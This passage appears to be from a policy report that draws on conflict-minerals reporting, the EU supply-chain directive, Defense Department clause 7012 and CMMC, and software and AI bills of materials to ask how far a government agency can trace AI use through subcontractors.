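The best evidence comes from metal supply chains. A 2010 US law led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, to require yearly reports from companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. These companies have to ask whether the minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. A phone maker asks its suppliers, who ask theirs, and no one can answer until the question reaches the smelter.

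The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last report the law required from GAO, estimates that 62% of the companies that investigated their supply chains still couldn't tell whether the minerals came from those countries. Another 33% concluded that they might have, and none could rule it out. The estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The estimated share that couldn't confirm the source was 67% for 2015 (GAO, 2016) and 53% in GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings. With margins that wide, these figures don't clearly show that companies have improved.

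Companies had a standard form but still had trouble getting complete answers from suppliers. About 95% surveyed their suppliers, and 93% of those used the same industry template. But among the companies that ran a survey, 42% reported that some suppliers hadn't answered, and 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some distributors refused to answer, saying they hadn't made the product. Other suppliers answered for everything they sold, whether or not the customer had bought it. Suppliers could answer an AI questionnaire the same way. If the transcription vendor lists four model developers, the agency still doesn't know which of them received the interviews.

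The 62% is the share of companies that reported they didn't know, not the share of suppliers that failed to answer. One industry representative told GAO that a company may work with about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. If each supplier had a 99.9% chance of answering, the company would get a complete set of answers only 37% of the time. The remaining 63% is close to GAO's figure by coincidence, but the calculation shows that a company can get nearly all its answers and still have to report that it doesn't know. The benefits study has only a handful of suppliers, so it should get a complete set far more often.

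AI use can be easier to trace than minerals but harder to notice. A smelter mixes ore from many places, and the metal carries no record of its origin, whereas a model developer's servers normally log each request. But every company in the minerals chain can see that it is handling a metal part, while the agency sees only text, and nothing about a transcript shows that a model produced it.

The minerals industry also uses outside auditors to check smelters, because relatively few smelters process these metals. An estimated 79% of companies used the results. Audits of large model developers could work similarly for data handling. One audit of how a developer deletes recordings would help every customer whose suppliers use that developer. It would do much less for disclosure, because the developer can't report its role to an agency it has never heard of. Suppliers that run downloaded models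 bypass the developer altogether. Even in minerals, smelters treat the countries they buy from as commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes publish only risk categories or one combined list for all their members.

The results might look better if enforcement were stronger. SEC staff said in 2017 that they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the detailed investigation, and this was still the latest notable change as of May 2026, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. Only seven of the 1,017 companies filed an independent audit in 2023. Some industry representatives told GAO that companies took the 2017 statement as permission not to comply, while others said that companies kept reporting because their customers expected it.

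The House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in a June letter to the President that many firms had avoided the region because they considered the rules unworkable. If customers ask for more AI disclosure than small vendors can supply, prime contractors may similarly drop the vendors that answer honestly. Good reporting also doesn't guarantee the result lawmakers wanted. GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, although the SEC disputed parts of its analysis. An agency could likewise have a perfect list of AI systems even though a developer has already used its recordings for training.

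### How far down the EU decided to look

In 2025, European lawmakers argued over whether a 2024 directive should require large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage beyond their direct suppliers. The Commission proposed restricting the duty to direct business partners. In *Omnibus I Revision of the Supply Chain Directive*, the think tank cep expected this to bring companies only limited relief, because some duties towards indirect partners would have remained.

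The final text, Directive 2026/470, extends beyond direct partners. It entered into force on March 18, 2026, according to the European Commission. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, notes that companies previously had to map their value chain and now have to identify only the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. For this step, the European Union tells companies to use reasonably available information, which generally rules out sending questions to suppliers.

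A company then investigates the risky areas in depth, whatever tier they are in. It may ask a business partner for information only when necessary, and if the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, only when it can't reasonably get the information elsewhere. If several partners could provide the information, it should first ask the one where the harm is most likely. If several areas are equally risky, it may start with those that involve its direct partners.

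In the benefits study, the agency would use this method to put its question directly to whoever holds the recordings, instead of relaying it through the consulting firm and the analytics company. In the model, that replaces several hand-offs with one. The agency would first have to suspect that a transcription vendor existed, which isn't hard when somebody has recorded hundreds of interviews. It would be much harder to guess that a freelancer had pasted notes into a chatbot. Under the directive, a company that took appropriate measures faces no penalty for missing a harm of that kind. The EDPB's opinion on processors allows no such gaps in the controller's list.

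The directive reflects a political decision about how much searching is worth the expense, so it doesn't measure what searching finds. Results will take years because companies don't have to comply until July 2029. The duty will then cover only companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and it doesn't require anyone to report AI use.

The same law also deliberately limits which questions can be passed down a chain. When a large company collects information for its sustainability report, a supplier with up to 1,000 employees may refuse to provide more than is specified in a set of voluntary standards, and a contract term requiring more doesn't bind the supplier. An eight-person transcription vendor could therefore refuse extra questions about its carbon emissions, but the directive gives it no right to refuse to say which AI model it uses.

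## Did flow-down clauses protect defence data?

Since 2013, years before customers began writing AI clauses, the US Defense Department has required its contractors to pass a data-protection duty down to their subcontractors. Its suppliers depend on its orders far more than a model developer depends on GSA's, and it can audit them. The results were still poor enough that the department decided to require outside inspections, but it suspended most of that plan in July 2026.

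### What the clause asks of each tier

The duty is in contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012, or clause 7012 from here on. DFARS is the department's supplement to the FAR. The clause protects "covered defense information", which according to the Federal Register (2016) includes every category of controlled unclassified information. This material isn't secret, but the government doesn't want it to circulate freely. A typical example is the engineering drawing for a missile bracket. The clause applies to a contractor's own unclassified computers, so a machine shop that makes the bracket has to secure any computer that holds the drawing.

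The security rules come from SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision lists 110 requirements, such as multi-factor login and limits on who can open which files. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* explains that the department now requires the second revision rather than the version current when it asks for bids. A contractor that puts the information in an outside cloud service must choose one with security equivalent to the "moderate" level of FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use.

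Contractors must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects the information or the computers that hold it. They must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case investigators want them.

Paragraph (m) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023) requires a contractor to include the clause in any subcontract that will involve covered defense information or "operationally critical support", such as transport that a military deployment depends on. This applies to subcontracts for commercial products and services too. The contractor may change the clause only to name the parties, and it must keep paragraph (m), so the subcontractor has to do the same with its own subcontracts. According to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense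 Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, the department leaves the clause out only when a contract is solely for off-the-shelf items.

The ban on alterations stops a company from narrowing the definitions when it copies the clause. Incident notice is also faster than in the AI chain, because a subcontractor at any tier reports directly to the department within its own 72-hour limit. It then gives the report number to the company above it, which passes the number up to the prime, so the prime at least learns that an incident happened.

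Paragraph (m) is weaker where the contractor must decide whether the material a supplier needs is still covered defense information. The contractor may consult the contracting officer if unsure. If the missile drawing carries no marking, or an engineer redraws part of it for the supplier, the contractor may conclude in good faith that the supplier doesn't need the clause.

### What the auditors found

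The Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defence contracts worth at least $1 million for its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors dropped 17 because the contract had expired, involved no controlled information, or kept that information on government networks. They tested security at the remaining nine and found deficiencies among them, including in multifactor login, passwords, the handling of known software flaws, and the protection of removable drives.

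The sample was small and not random, so nine out of nine doesn't give a failure rate for the industry. It is also little direct evidence about subcontractors, because the auditors chose companies by the size of their contracts with the department. One of the deficiencies did concern a lower tier, as the auditors found problems with how contractors oversaw the outside firms that protected their networks.

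The audit was at least as critical of the department. Contracting offices hadn't checked contractors' security before awarding contracts, didn't always know which contracts required a company to hold controlled information, and failed to mark documents properly. The department therefore didn't know how much of its information contractors held. In a separate episode, classified material remained unprotected in a contractor's commercial cloud and webmail for almost two years.

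In response, the department has since late 2020 required most contractors subject to the security rules to enter a self-assessment score in a government database before winning new work. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* noted that the new rule did not cover existing contracts unless the department extended them after November 30, 2020. GSA's AI clause has a similar gap.

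The new rule also didn't set a passing score. A company could report that it had met half the requirements and still be eligible for the contract. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87% had scores below 70. CyberSheath, which paid for the survey, sells compliance services to defence contractors and so had a reason to publicise the result. Still, the figure suggests that many contractors reported their failures honestly and faced few consequences.

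Other contractors greatly overstated their scores. MorseCorp, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant it hired told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142. MorseCorp didn't correct the figure in the database until June 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena, and it later settled a False Claims Act case. One case can't show how often scores are wrong, but this one shows that a signed score can be off by 246 points and that an outside assessment didn't help the department while the contractor kept the result to itself.

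The weaknesses persisted. The DoD inspector general's special report *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) drew on both audits and fraud investigations. The inspector general's records show that two recommendations from the 2019 audit were still open as of May 2025, including one for the department's chief information officer to provide a policy covering contractors' own systems.

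### Replacing the signature with an inspection

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC) was meant to fix unreliable self-assessment. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, argued that in-person, independent audits were "a fundamental necessity" for clause 7012 to work.

CMMC adds few new security requirements for most companies and mainly changes who checks the existing ones. Level 1 covers basic contract information and needs only a self-assessment. Level 2 covers controlled information and uses the same 110 requirements as clause 7012, checked either by the company itself or by a CMMC-approved private assessor. Level 3, for the most sensitive programmes, adds further requirements and an assessment by government staff.

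The programme has its own flow-down clause, 252.204-7021. The level a subcontractor needs depends mainly on the information it receives, so a fourth-tier machine shop with controlled drawings needs Level 2, while a larger supplier without them may need only Level 1. Subcontractors must also submit their self-assessment results and affirm that they continue to comply (Federal Register, 2025). A prime must make sure that a subcontractor has the right status before hiring it, but can't look up the subcontractor's record in the government database. It has to ask the subcontractor, which brings back some of the dependence on a supplier's word that CMMC was supposed to remove.

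Foley & Lardner's *The CMMC Contract Clause Is Here* describes a rollout in four phases over three years.

| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 as a condition of winning a contract | In force |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | November 10, 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
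| 4 | November 10, 2028 | Requirements in all contracts the programme covers | Suspended |

On July 13, 2026, the War Department (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced the suspension and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there weren't enough assessors to finish the evaluations by November. Programme offices can now ask only for self-assessments. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that contracting officers must also remove the outside-assessment terms from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. Clause 7012 still binds every contractor and subcontractor that handles the information.

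The department did this by memo. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* explains that the regulation and its contract clause remain in force unchanged, and that the department has only stopped using its discretion to ask for the higher assessments. It could therefore bring them back without writing a new rule, which makes it hard for a small supplier to decide whether to pay for a certificate.

### Assessors, costs and small suppliers

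The department estimated that nearly 80,000 organisations would eventually need CMMC Level 2 certification, but fewer than 800 had it by January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Secureframe automates CMMC compliance with secure infrastructure and AI SSPs*. Those figures accompanied a vendor's product launch, but the experts interviewed in Host's (2026) *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* also described a shortage. They thought the programme needed thousands of assessors, not the roughly 100 it had.

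With 100 assessors, each would have about 800 companies to certify. At two a week, that would take more than seven years. A certificate lasts only three years, so the first companies would need new ones long before the last had been assessed. In practice, demand would have built up more gradually, because a company needs a certificate only when it wants a contract that requires one.

The cost estimates vary because they count different things. August Schell's *CMMC Phase II Suspended* quotes a Small Business Administration analysis that puts the cost to a small firm at about $593,800 with outside certification and $388,600 with self-assessment. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, puts the assessment alone at $30,000 to $50,000. If the government's figures are right, about two-thirds of the cost remains even without outside certification. Much of that presumably goes to meeting security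 requirements that clause 7012 had already imposed. A firm that finds certification unaffordable may therefore never have fully paid for compliance with that clause.

Davies argued that the costs and the shortage of assessors were "freezing critical suppliers out of the market", MeriTalk reported. This is a problem for the department, which needs more manufacturers. It can also help or harm the chain's security. A small supplier that leaves can no longer leak a drawing, but a prime with fewer suppliers to choose from has less reason to drop a careless one.

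Davies said in September that the department had received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and more than half favoured pausing and reforming the programme, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. The respondents included many companies that would have had to pay for certification. But the Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and would lose most from a permanent suspension, wrote that self-assessment had already been tried in the industry and failed. The 2019 audit and the MorseCorp scores give that claim some support.

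Recent surveys also come from companies that sell compliance services. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which found contractors growing more confident than their evidence justified. Redspin, another CMMC firm, found that most of its respondents had Level 2 or were still working towards it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Contractors that answer a compliance firm's survey are probably more interested in compliance than the average machine shop, so Redspin's finding in particular may be too optimistic.

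In late October the task force set out several short- and medium-term steps for the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Davies had already said that the department wanted to move from point-in-time assessments to more continuous ones. Until it does, it is relying on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led checks.

### A magnet in the F-35

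Two cases outside clause 7012 show that those at the top of a defence chain can miss breaches further down even when the rule is clear. In September 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighter jets because they contained a magnet made with a cobalt and samarium alloy from China. US purchasing rules bar such metal from military aircraft. The magnet was in a pump in the jet's turbomachine, which helps to start the engine and provides emergency power. Honeywell makes the turbomachine, and Lockheed Martin is the jet's prime contractor. The alloy had entered the chain several tiers below Lockheed.

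The programme office said that all of the more than 825 jets delivered by then contained the part. Contractors pass the restriction on foreign metal down to their suppliers by contract, as they do with clause 7012, but it evidently either did not reach the company that bought the alloy or did not change what that company bought. The Pentagon had already granted waivers in 2012 and 2013 for Chinese magnets in F-35 parts, some of them from Honeywell.

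The programme office concluded that the magnet posed no safety or security risk. In October 2022 the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, William LaPlante, signed a national security waiver and deliveries resumed. Refusing the jets would have hurt the Pentagon more than accepting them. An agency that learns in the tenth month of a study that its interviews went through an unapproved AI developer would be in a similar position, since discarding the study would mostly hurt the agency.

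A July 2025 GAO report examined the US Department of Defense's dependence on foreign suppliers. The department buys from more than 200,000 suppliers, and the main federal purchasing database gives little information about where they make their goods or where the parts and materials come from. GAO recommended that the department test a contract requirement for suppliers to provide countries of origin. Even for physical goods, which can be analysed in a laboratory, the buyer's information about lower tiers depends on someone having a duty to supply it.

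### Engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

The second case involved a short contracting chain. In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, including some that held sensitive unclassified data. The engineers had no direct access, so they described the work to "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, who entered the commands. Many escorts knew much less about the software than the engineers, so they couldn't reliably tell harmless commands from malicious ones. ProPublica didn't identify any data theft through this arrangement.

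Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that the company had submitted to the department in February 2025. The plan mentioned escorted access for people without clearances but didn't mention China or foreign engineers, so a reviewer could have approved it without learning that engineers in China were involved. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the first article. The department ordered a review and later banned cloud vendors from using staff in China on its systems. It also required vendors to keep records of foreign engineers' work, including their countries and the commands they used.

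The disclosure was too general to be useful. Privity wasn't the problem, because Microsoft had a direct relationship with the department, and no subcontractor had dropped a clause. An AI disclosure can also be too general. "Uses automated transcription with human review" would truthfully describe a vendor that sends every recording to a developer abroad and has one person check a sample of the transcripts. The agency would learn more by asking which company receives the recordings and in which country it processes them.

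### What an inspector can check when the tool is a chatbot

Clause 7012 already covers some AI use, though it doesn't mention AI. A chatbot hosted on someone else's servers is an outside cloud service. If an engineer at the machine shop pastes notes from a controlled drawing into a consumer chatbot account, the shop has very probably broken the FedRAMP rule, because consumer chatbots generally don't have the required level of security. The duty depends on the information being handled, so the department didn't have to define AI.

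The cloud rule also partly solves the flow-up problem. The machine shop doesn't have to negotiate with a model developer, because it can buy a version of a model from a cloud company that already has government approval. The cloud company goes through the approval process once for all its customers, which is worthwhile because defence contractors are a large enough market. The approval concerns security, however, so a customer that doesn't want its data used for training would still have to read the terms on that.

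Similar duties may soon apply to civilian work. According to Skadden (2026), a proposed FAR rule would extend the newer third revision of the NIST standard to all federal contractors that handle controlled information. Claimants' personal details would probably count as controlled information. Under such a rule, the analytics company, the transcription vendor and the freelancer would all have to secure the computers that held the interviews.

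An assessor can test for a second login factor by trying to log in without one. The standard also requires companies to control outside services, which the assessor can test by reviewing the list of approved services and trying to open a chatbot site from an office computer. The result holds only for that computer on that day, but the next assessor can repeat the test.

The freelancer's notes are harder to check. If the freelancer pasted them into a chatbot from a personal laptop, the analytics company's network would have no record of it, and its systems could still pass all 110 requirements. The chat history is in an account that the assessor has no right to open, and the chatbot's summary looks like any other text in a document. An assessor can't verify a training ban either, because the developer trains on its own machines and an inspection of the vendor's office can't show whether training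 happened.

Marking would be less of a problem in a study like this than it is for the department. Harper reports that companies responding to the department's review blamed "inconsistent" marking of controlled information for creating friction. A defence prime contractor may hold thousands of documents of uncertain status. The agency's only sensitive material is the interviews, and it can declare all of it protected, including notes and summaries, before the first interview. It can also ask the analytics company to remove names before sending anything to a supplier, so that fewer companies hold material that needs protection.

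The analytics company could also give the freelancer a company laptop, or a remote desktop that blocks copying and chatbot sites, and keep the notes there. An assessor could inspect those settings, unlike a promise in a freelance agreement. A freelancer who was far behind schedule could still photograph the screen and upload the picture to a chatbot, but that would take some effort, and they could hardly claim not to have known it was forbidden.

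## Can a bill of materials reveal the AI inside a supplier's work?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. A tool can produce much of it by reading the software's files, so the customer depends less on a project manager remembering which AI a vendor uses. An SBOM works only where a supplier delivers software, and the quality of SBOMs varies widely.

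### What the list contains

The current US baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in 13 other countries. It has 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and the method used to compute the hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The other nine describe the list itself, including who made it, when and with which tool.

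Software tools almost always generate these lists. A tool scans the project's folder for a manifest, where the developers record the packages they asked for, and a lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package, including those that other packages needed. It copies the names and versions into a standard format, usually SPDX or CycloneDX. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes an entry from one project that gives the name "facenet-pytorch", version 2.5.3, the MIT licence and an identifier for looking the package up. A project's own files often omit licences and producers, so some tools search for them online.

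Components contain other components, so the lists nest. A company that builds a supplier's software into its product can copy the supplier's list into its own or link to it. CISA notes that linking works only if the customer can open every linked list. Each author can also sign a list digitally, so a company in the middle can't shorten it unnoticed. This is an advantage over questionnaires, whose answers can lose detail as they pass up the chain. However, a signature doesn't show that the original list was accurate.

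If a field has no value, the author should mark it as unknown or withheld. A vendor that treats its choice of model as a trade secret can withhold it, but CISA lets customers regard a list as incomplete if essential data is withheld.

### The transcription vendor's list

For the call-centre assistant, which contains the transcription vendor's software, a simplified nested list might look like this.

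| Component | Version | Producer | Part of | What it reveals about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre assistant | 1.4 | Consulting firm | The product itself | Nothing the agency didn't know |
| Transcription software | 6.2 | Transcription vendor | Call-centre assistant | That a vendor is involved |
| Audio converter | 7.1 | Open-source project | Transcription software | Nothing |
| API library | 2.3 | Model developer | Transcription software | That the software can send requests to this developer |
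| Web-request library | 0.28 | Open-source project | API library | Nothing |

The API library is a package that a developer publishes so that other programs can call its models. From the library's row in the bill of materials, the agency learns the name of a company it has no contract with.

The model isn't in the table because it runs on the developer's computers, and the vendor's code refers to it only by name, perhaps in a settings file. The library's presence doesn't prove that the vendor uses the developer's models, since it could be left over from an abandoned trial. Some developers also accept requests in a competitor's format, so a vendor can use one company's library to send recordings to another. The agency would then be wrong about who receives the calls, even though its list of packages is accurate.

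If the vendor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the model is a file that an SBOM can identify precisely by its hash. But CISA lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code. Model weights arguably aren't code, yet CISA also describes AI as software and counts AI systems among possible components, so a vendor could defend either listing the model or leaving it out.

### US and EU rules

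SBOMs entered US purchasing policy through a May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as mandating them in federal software procurement, but OMB later let each agency decide whether to ask for one. From 2022, OMB did require a signed form in which software producers attested that they followed secure development practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the form to the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached federal agencies through a supplier's software.

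In July 2021 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the first minimum elements, with seven data fields. They covered only top-level components, the ones a product uses directly. Under that version, the consulting firm could have listed the transcription software and left out the API library. The 2026 revision covers every component, however deep. This is the most useful change for anyone looking for a model developer two contracts down, but the revision is guidance and creates no new requirements.

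OMB ended the attestation requirement on January 23, 2026. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) criticises the old policy for its "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies may still use the form, and they may write contracts that require a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, OMB advises specifying an SBOM of the runtime production environment, meaning the software that is running. That advice suits the transcription vendor, whose product runs on its own servers. But to get the vendor's SBOM, an agency depends on flow-down, as it does for every other duty.

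The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as apps and connected devices, to include in their technical documentation an SBOM that covers at least the top-level components. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) gives December 2027 as the deadline for full compliance. The act's duty to report exploited security flaws had an earlier start date of September 2026.

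The technical documentation is mainly for regulators, and manufacturers don't have to give the SBOM to customers. The act also covers remote processing only where a product needs it to work, which leaves out most services that run entirely on a supplier's servers. It would probably apply if the vendor sold an app that sent audio to its servers, but probably not if the vendor only had a website for uploading recordings.

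### How far the tools agree

Different tools often list very different packages for the same software. Wang and colleagues ran six tools on 3,287 projects and compared their output in pairs. Average agreement on which packages a project contained was 7.84% for C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. Some pairs had almost nothing in common, but the best pair for Java, Syft and cdxgen, reached 64% agreement. The researchers repeated the comparison a year later with newer versions of the tools, and the gaps remained.

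Prado and colleagues looked for the reasons by comparing the output of three tools with freshly generated lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, and calculating the average share of packages each tool found.

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The JavaScript figures are low mostly because Syft and Trivy tend to exclude packages that developers need only for building or testing. In one project, Syft found all 2,249 packages in the finished program and none of the 4,930 used only in development. The agency would lose little from this, because testing tools don't normally receive callers' recordings. But it means two honest suppliers can send very different lists for similar products.

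An empty list is a worse problem. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced SBOMs with no components. Wang and colleagues found that every tool filled in the formats' mandatory fields, and warned of an "illusion of completeness". A purchasing system that checks only the format could accept an empty list from a vendor whose software depends on a dozen AI packages.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that Syft and Trivy matched the true list of dependencies when they had lockfiles. This fits the Rust results above better than the JavaScript ones. An agency could therefore reasonably require vendors to generate the list from a lockfile and to either include development packages or state that they left them out.

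Even a long list can omit the name of the company behind each component, which is the field that matters most here. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected the SBOMs that GitHub generates for 10,000 popular projects. None met the 2021 minimum elements, because none listed a supplier for any component. The three tools that Prado and colleagues tested never filled in the supplier field either. In a study by Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's tool filled it in for about 79% of packages. Checking by hand, the researchers could also identify the supplier of 513 out of 660 Python packages. So the information often exists, but most tools don't collect it.

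The package name of a well-known developer's API library usually identifies the company. General-purpose toolkits that can call many developers' models are harder to interpret, and GitHub's generator leaves out the dependencies of any component without a recorded version. Only 29.9% of the Python projects had versions for all their top-level components, compared with 98.8% of the Swift projects. Much AI software is written in Python, so a developer's library could easily be missing from the list because someone forgot to give a version number for the toolkit that depends on it.

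### Bills of materials for AI

An ordinary SBOM has no place for a model's training data or known weaknesses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA's 2023 position that models and their data should be in SBOMs, and both main formats have since added fields for them.

CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models. An author can attach a model card with the model's task, architecture, datasets, test results, intended uses and limitations. CycloneDX also lets an author list outside services, with each service's provider, web address and direction of data flow. The transcription vendor would need this service entry most, because it can record that audio goes to the developer and text comes back. SPDX has an AI profile, with fields for training information, limitations, safety risks, energy use and degree of autonomy, and a separate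 profile for datasets.

G7 governments have also agreed on what to ask for. Their cybersecurity agencies set out the idea in June 2025 in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 voluntary minimum elements in seven groups, which cover the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance, and the list itself.

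Two elements would be especially useful to the agency. "System data flow" covers how data moves between components, including the APIs of outside services. "System data usage" can include what the APIs log and whether anyone uses the data to improve the model, which bears directly on a training ban. But the group's example for data usage is a link to technical documentation, and the developer could change the linked page without any change appearing in the vendor's list.

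AI bills of materials generated automatically today leave out much of this information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate them for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7. These scores overstate how informative the lists are, because 20 points come from required fields that every list had, such as a serial number and a format version. The average for the model-card fields, which hold most of the information specific to AI, was 19.5%.

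The generator found a licence for 73% of the models and named datasets for 39%. Only 211 models had a description the researchers considered meaningful. The autonomy field was empty for every model. The generator may have missed information that developers gave in ordinary prose, so these figures reflect what software can extract better than what developers wrote. The figures also cover only public models. A company that sells access to a model through an API may publish a long technical report without naming the model's training data.

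### A hosted model that changes

Suppose the developer replaces its speech model in March. The vendor's own software hasn't changed, so there is no new release to prompt an updated SBOM. If the vendor's code requests the model by a general name that always points to the latest version, its next call will use the new model, and the agency's existing SBOM will be wrong.

Some developers also offer dated versions of a model, which stay available until the developer retires them. A vendor that requests a dated version can list it, so the agency will at least know what the vendor asked for, but neither can check it against the model file. The G7 group tells authors to mark a version as unknown if the producer doesn't provide one, and a hash as unknown if they can't access the file, as is normal with an API. The vendor could therefore follow the guidance honestly and still leave the agency unable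 to detect the March replacement.

CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes too often for the usual exchange of lists and suggests that an API could supply snapshots instead. Even frequent snapshots of the vendor's software would miss a change to the model on the developer's servers. Records like those GSA's clause lets agencies see for agentic systems would be more useful, if the developer reports the model version with its answers.

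### A model with an unrecorded parent

A vendor may download a speech model that somebody made by fine-tuning an older model or by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. If the model's page doesn't mention the parent model, the vendor can't list the parent in its bill of materials.

BSA calls this "hidden lineage" and says fine-tuning, distillation and repeated re-labelling are ordinary practices that obscure where a model came from. BSA was arguing against limits on foreign-made components, so it had an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the problem is real. BSA also says a model's connections to its predecessors persist in its weights. That is plausible for a fine-tuned model, which starts from its parent's weights, but a distilled model may share none of them.

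Hashes can identify only exact copies of a model. If someone uploads a model under a new name without changing it, the two files have the same hash. Any fine-tuning changes the hash, as does converting the file to another format.

Whether the parent model belongs in the list depends on how "dependency" is defined. CISA defines it as a component that another one needs in order to operate. A fine-tuned model can usually run without its parent, so under this definition a vendor could omit the parent even if it knew which model that was. The G7 guidance is better on this point because it includes components that are "largely derived" from others. It also includes lineage in the model's description, but as free text alongside the model's capabilities and weaknesses, which makes it harder for software to check.

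Leaving the parent model out of a bill of materials doesn't weaken the training ban when the vendor runs the child model itself. The omission does matter for rules about foreign origin and for licence conditions that should have passed to the child. It can also matter for accuracy. If the parent often mistranscribes a particular accent, the child may too, and a published warning about the parent won't lead the agency to check the child.

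### An agent that picks its own tools

An AI agent can call other software while it works. Suppose the consulting firm turns its call-centre assistant into an agent, and a claimant speaks Somali. The agent finds a translation tool online and sends it the transcript. The translation company now has the claimant's personal details, but it wasn't on any list when the agency bought the product because nobody had chosen it yet.

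The G7 elements partly cover this situation. Authors can list the tools a system uses, the outside APIs it calls and the protocols its agents use to communicate. That works if the firm gives the agent a fixed set of tools, although the list would show which tools the agent may use, not which one handled a given call. If the agent can find new tools for itself, no list made beforehand can be complete. The working group considered an element for a system's level of autonomy but decided against a separate one, partly because countries may address autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules.

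An SBOM of the runtime environment, as OMB recommends for cloud platforms, wouldn't solve this either, because it records the software running on the supplier's machines and the translation tool runs on someone else's. Prado and colleagues excluded components that software selects while running, even for ordinary programs, so their coverage figures don't apply to agents.

The firm could instead block every outside service except those on an approved list. The list would then be accurate because the network enforces it. A claimant whose language none of the approved tools supports would have to wait for a human interpreter.

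### Work that isn't software

The benefits study has no SBOM because the agency receives a report, not software. Even a perfect SBOM for every program used in the study would describe only the programs, not who used them or what those people entered.

The analytics company could still ask the transcription vendor for a bill of materials and pass it up the chain. That would help with the recordings, because the vendor's software has components that can be listed. The list might not show that the vendor had replaced its typists with AI if the typists had used the same software, but a new API library or service entry would be a strong hint.

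The chatbot company's bill of materials would be identical whether or not a freelancer had pasted interview notes into the chatbot. A bill of materials also wouldn't reveal that a consultant had drafted a chapter with AI, since the finished document has no package name, version or hash for the model used.

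## What happened to data-handling duties in real breaches?

Six cases from 2022 to 2026 have enough recorded dates and statements to trace a data-handling duty through a subcontracting chain after a breach. Two involve no AI. In one, hackers reached the login company Okta through a support contractor. In the other, hackers stole insurance and pension records from a research firm called PBI. In two more cases, hackers got in through AI businesses: Salesloft, which sells an AI sales chatbot called Drift, and Mercor, which supplies training data to model developers.

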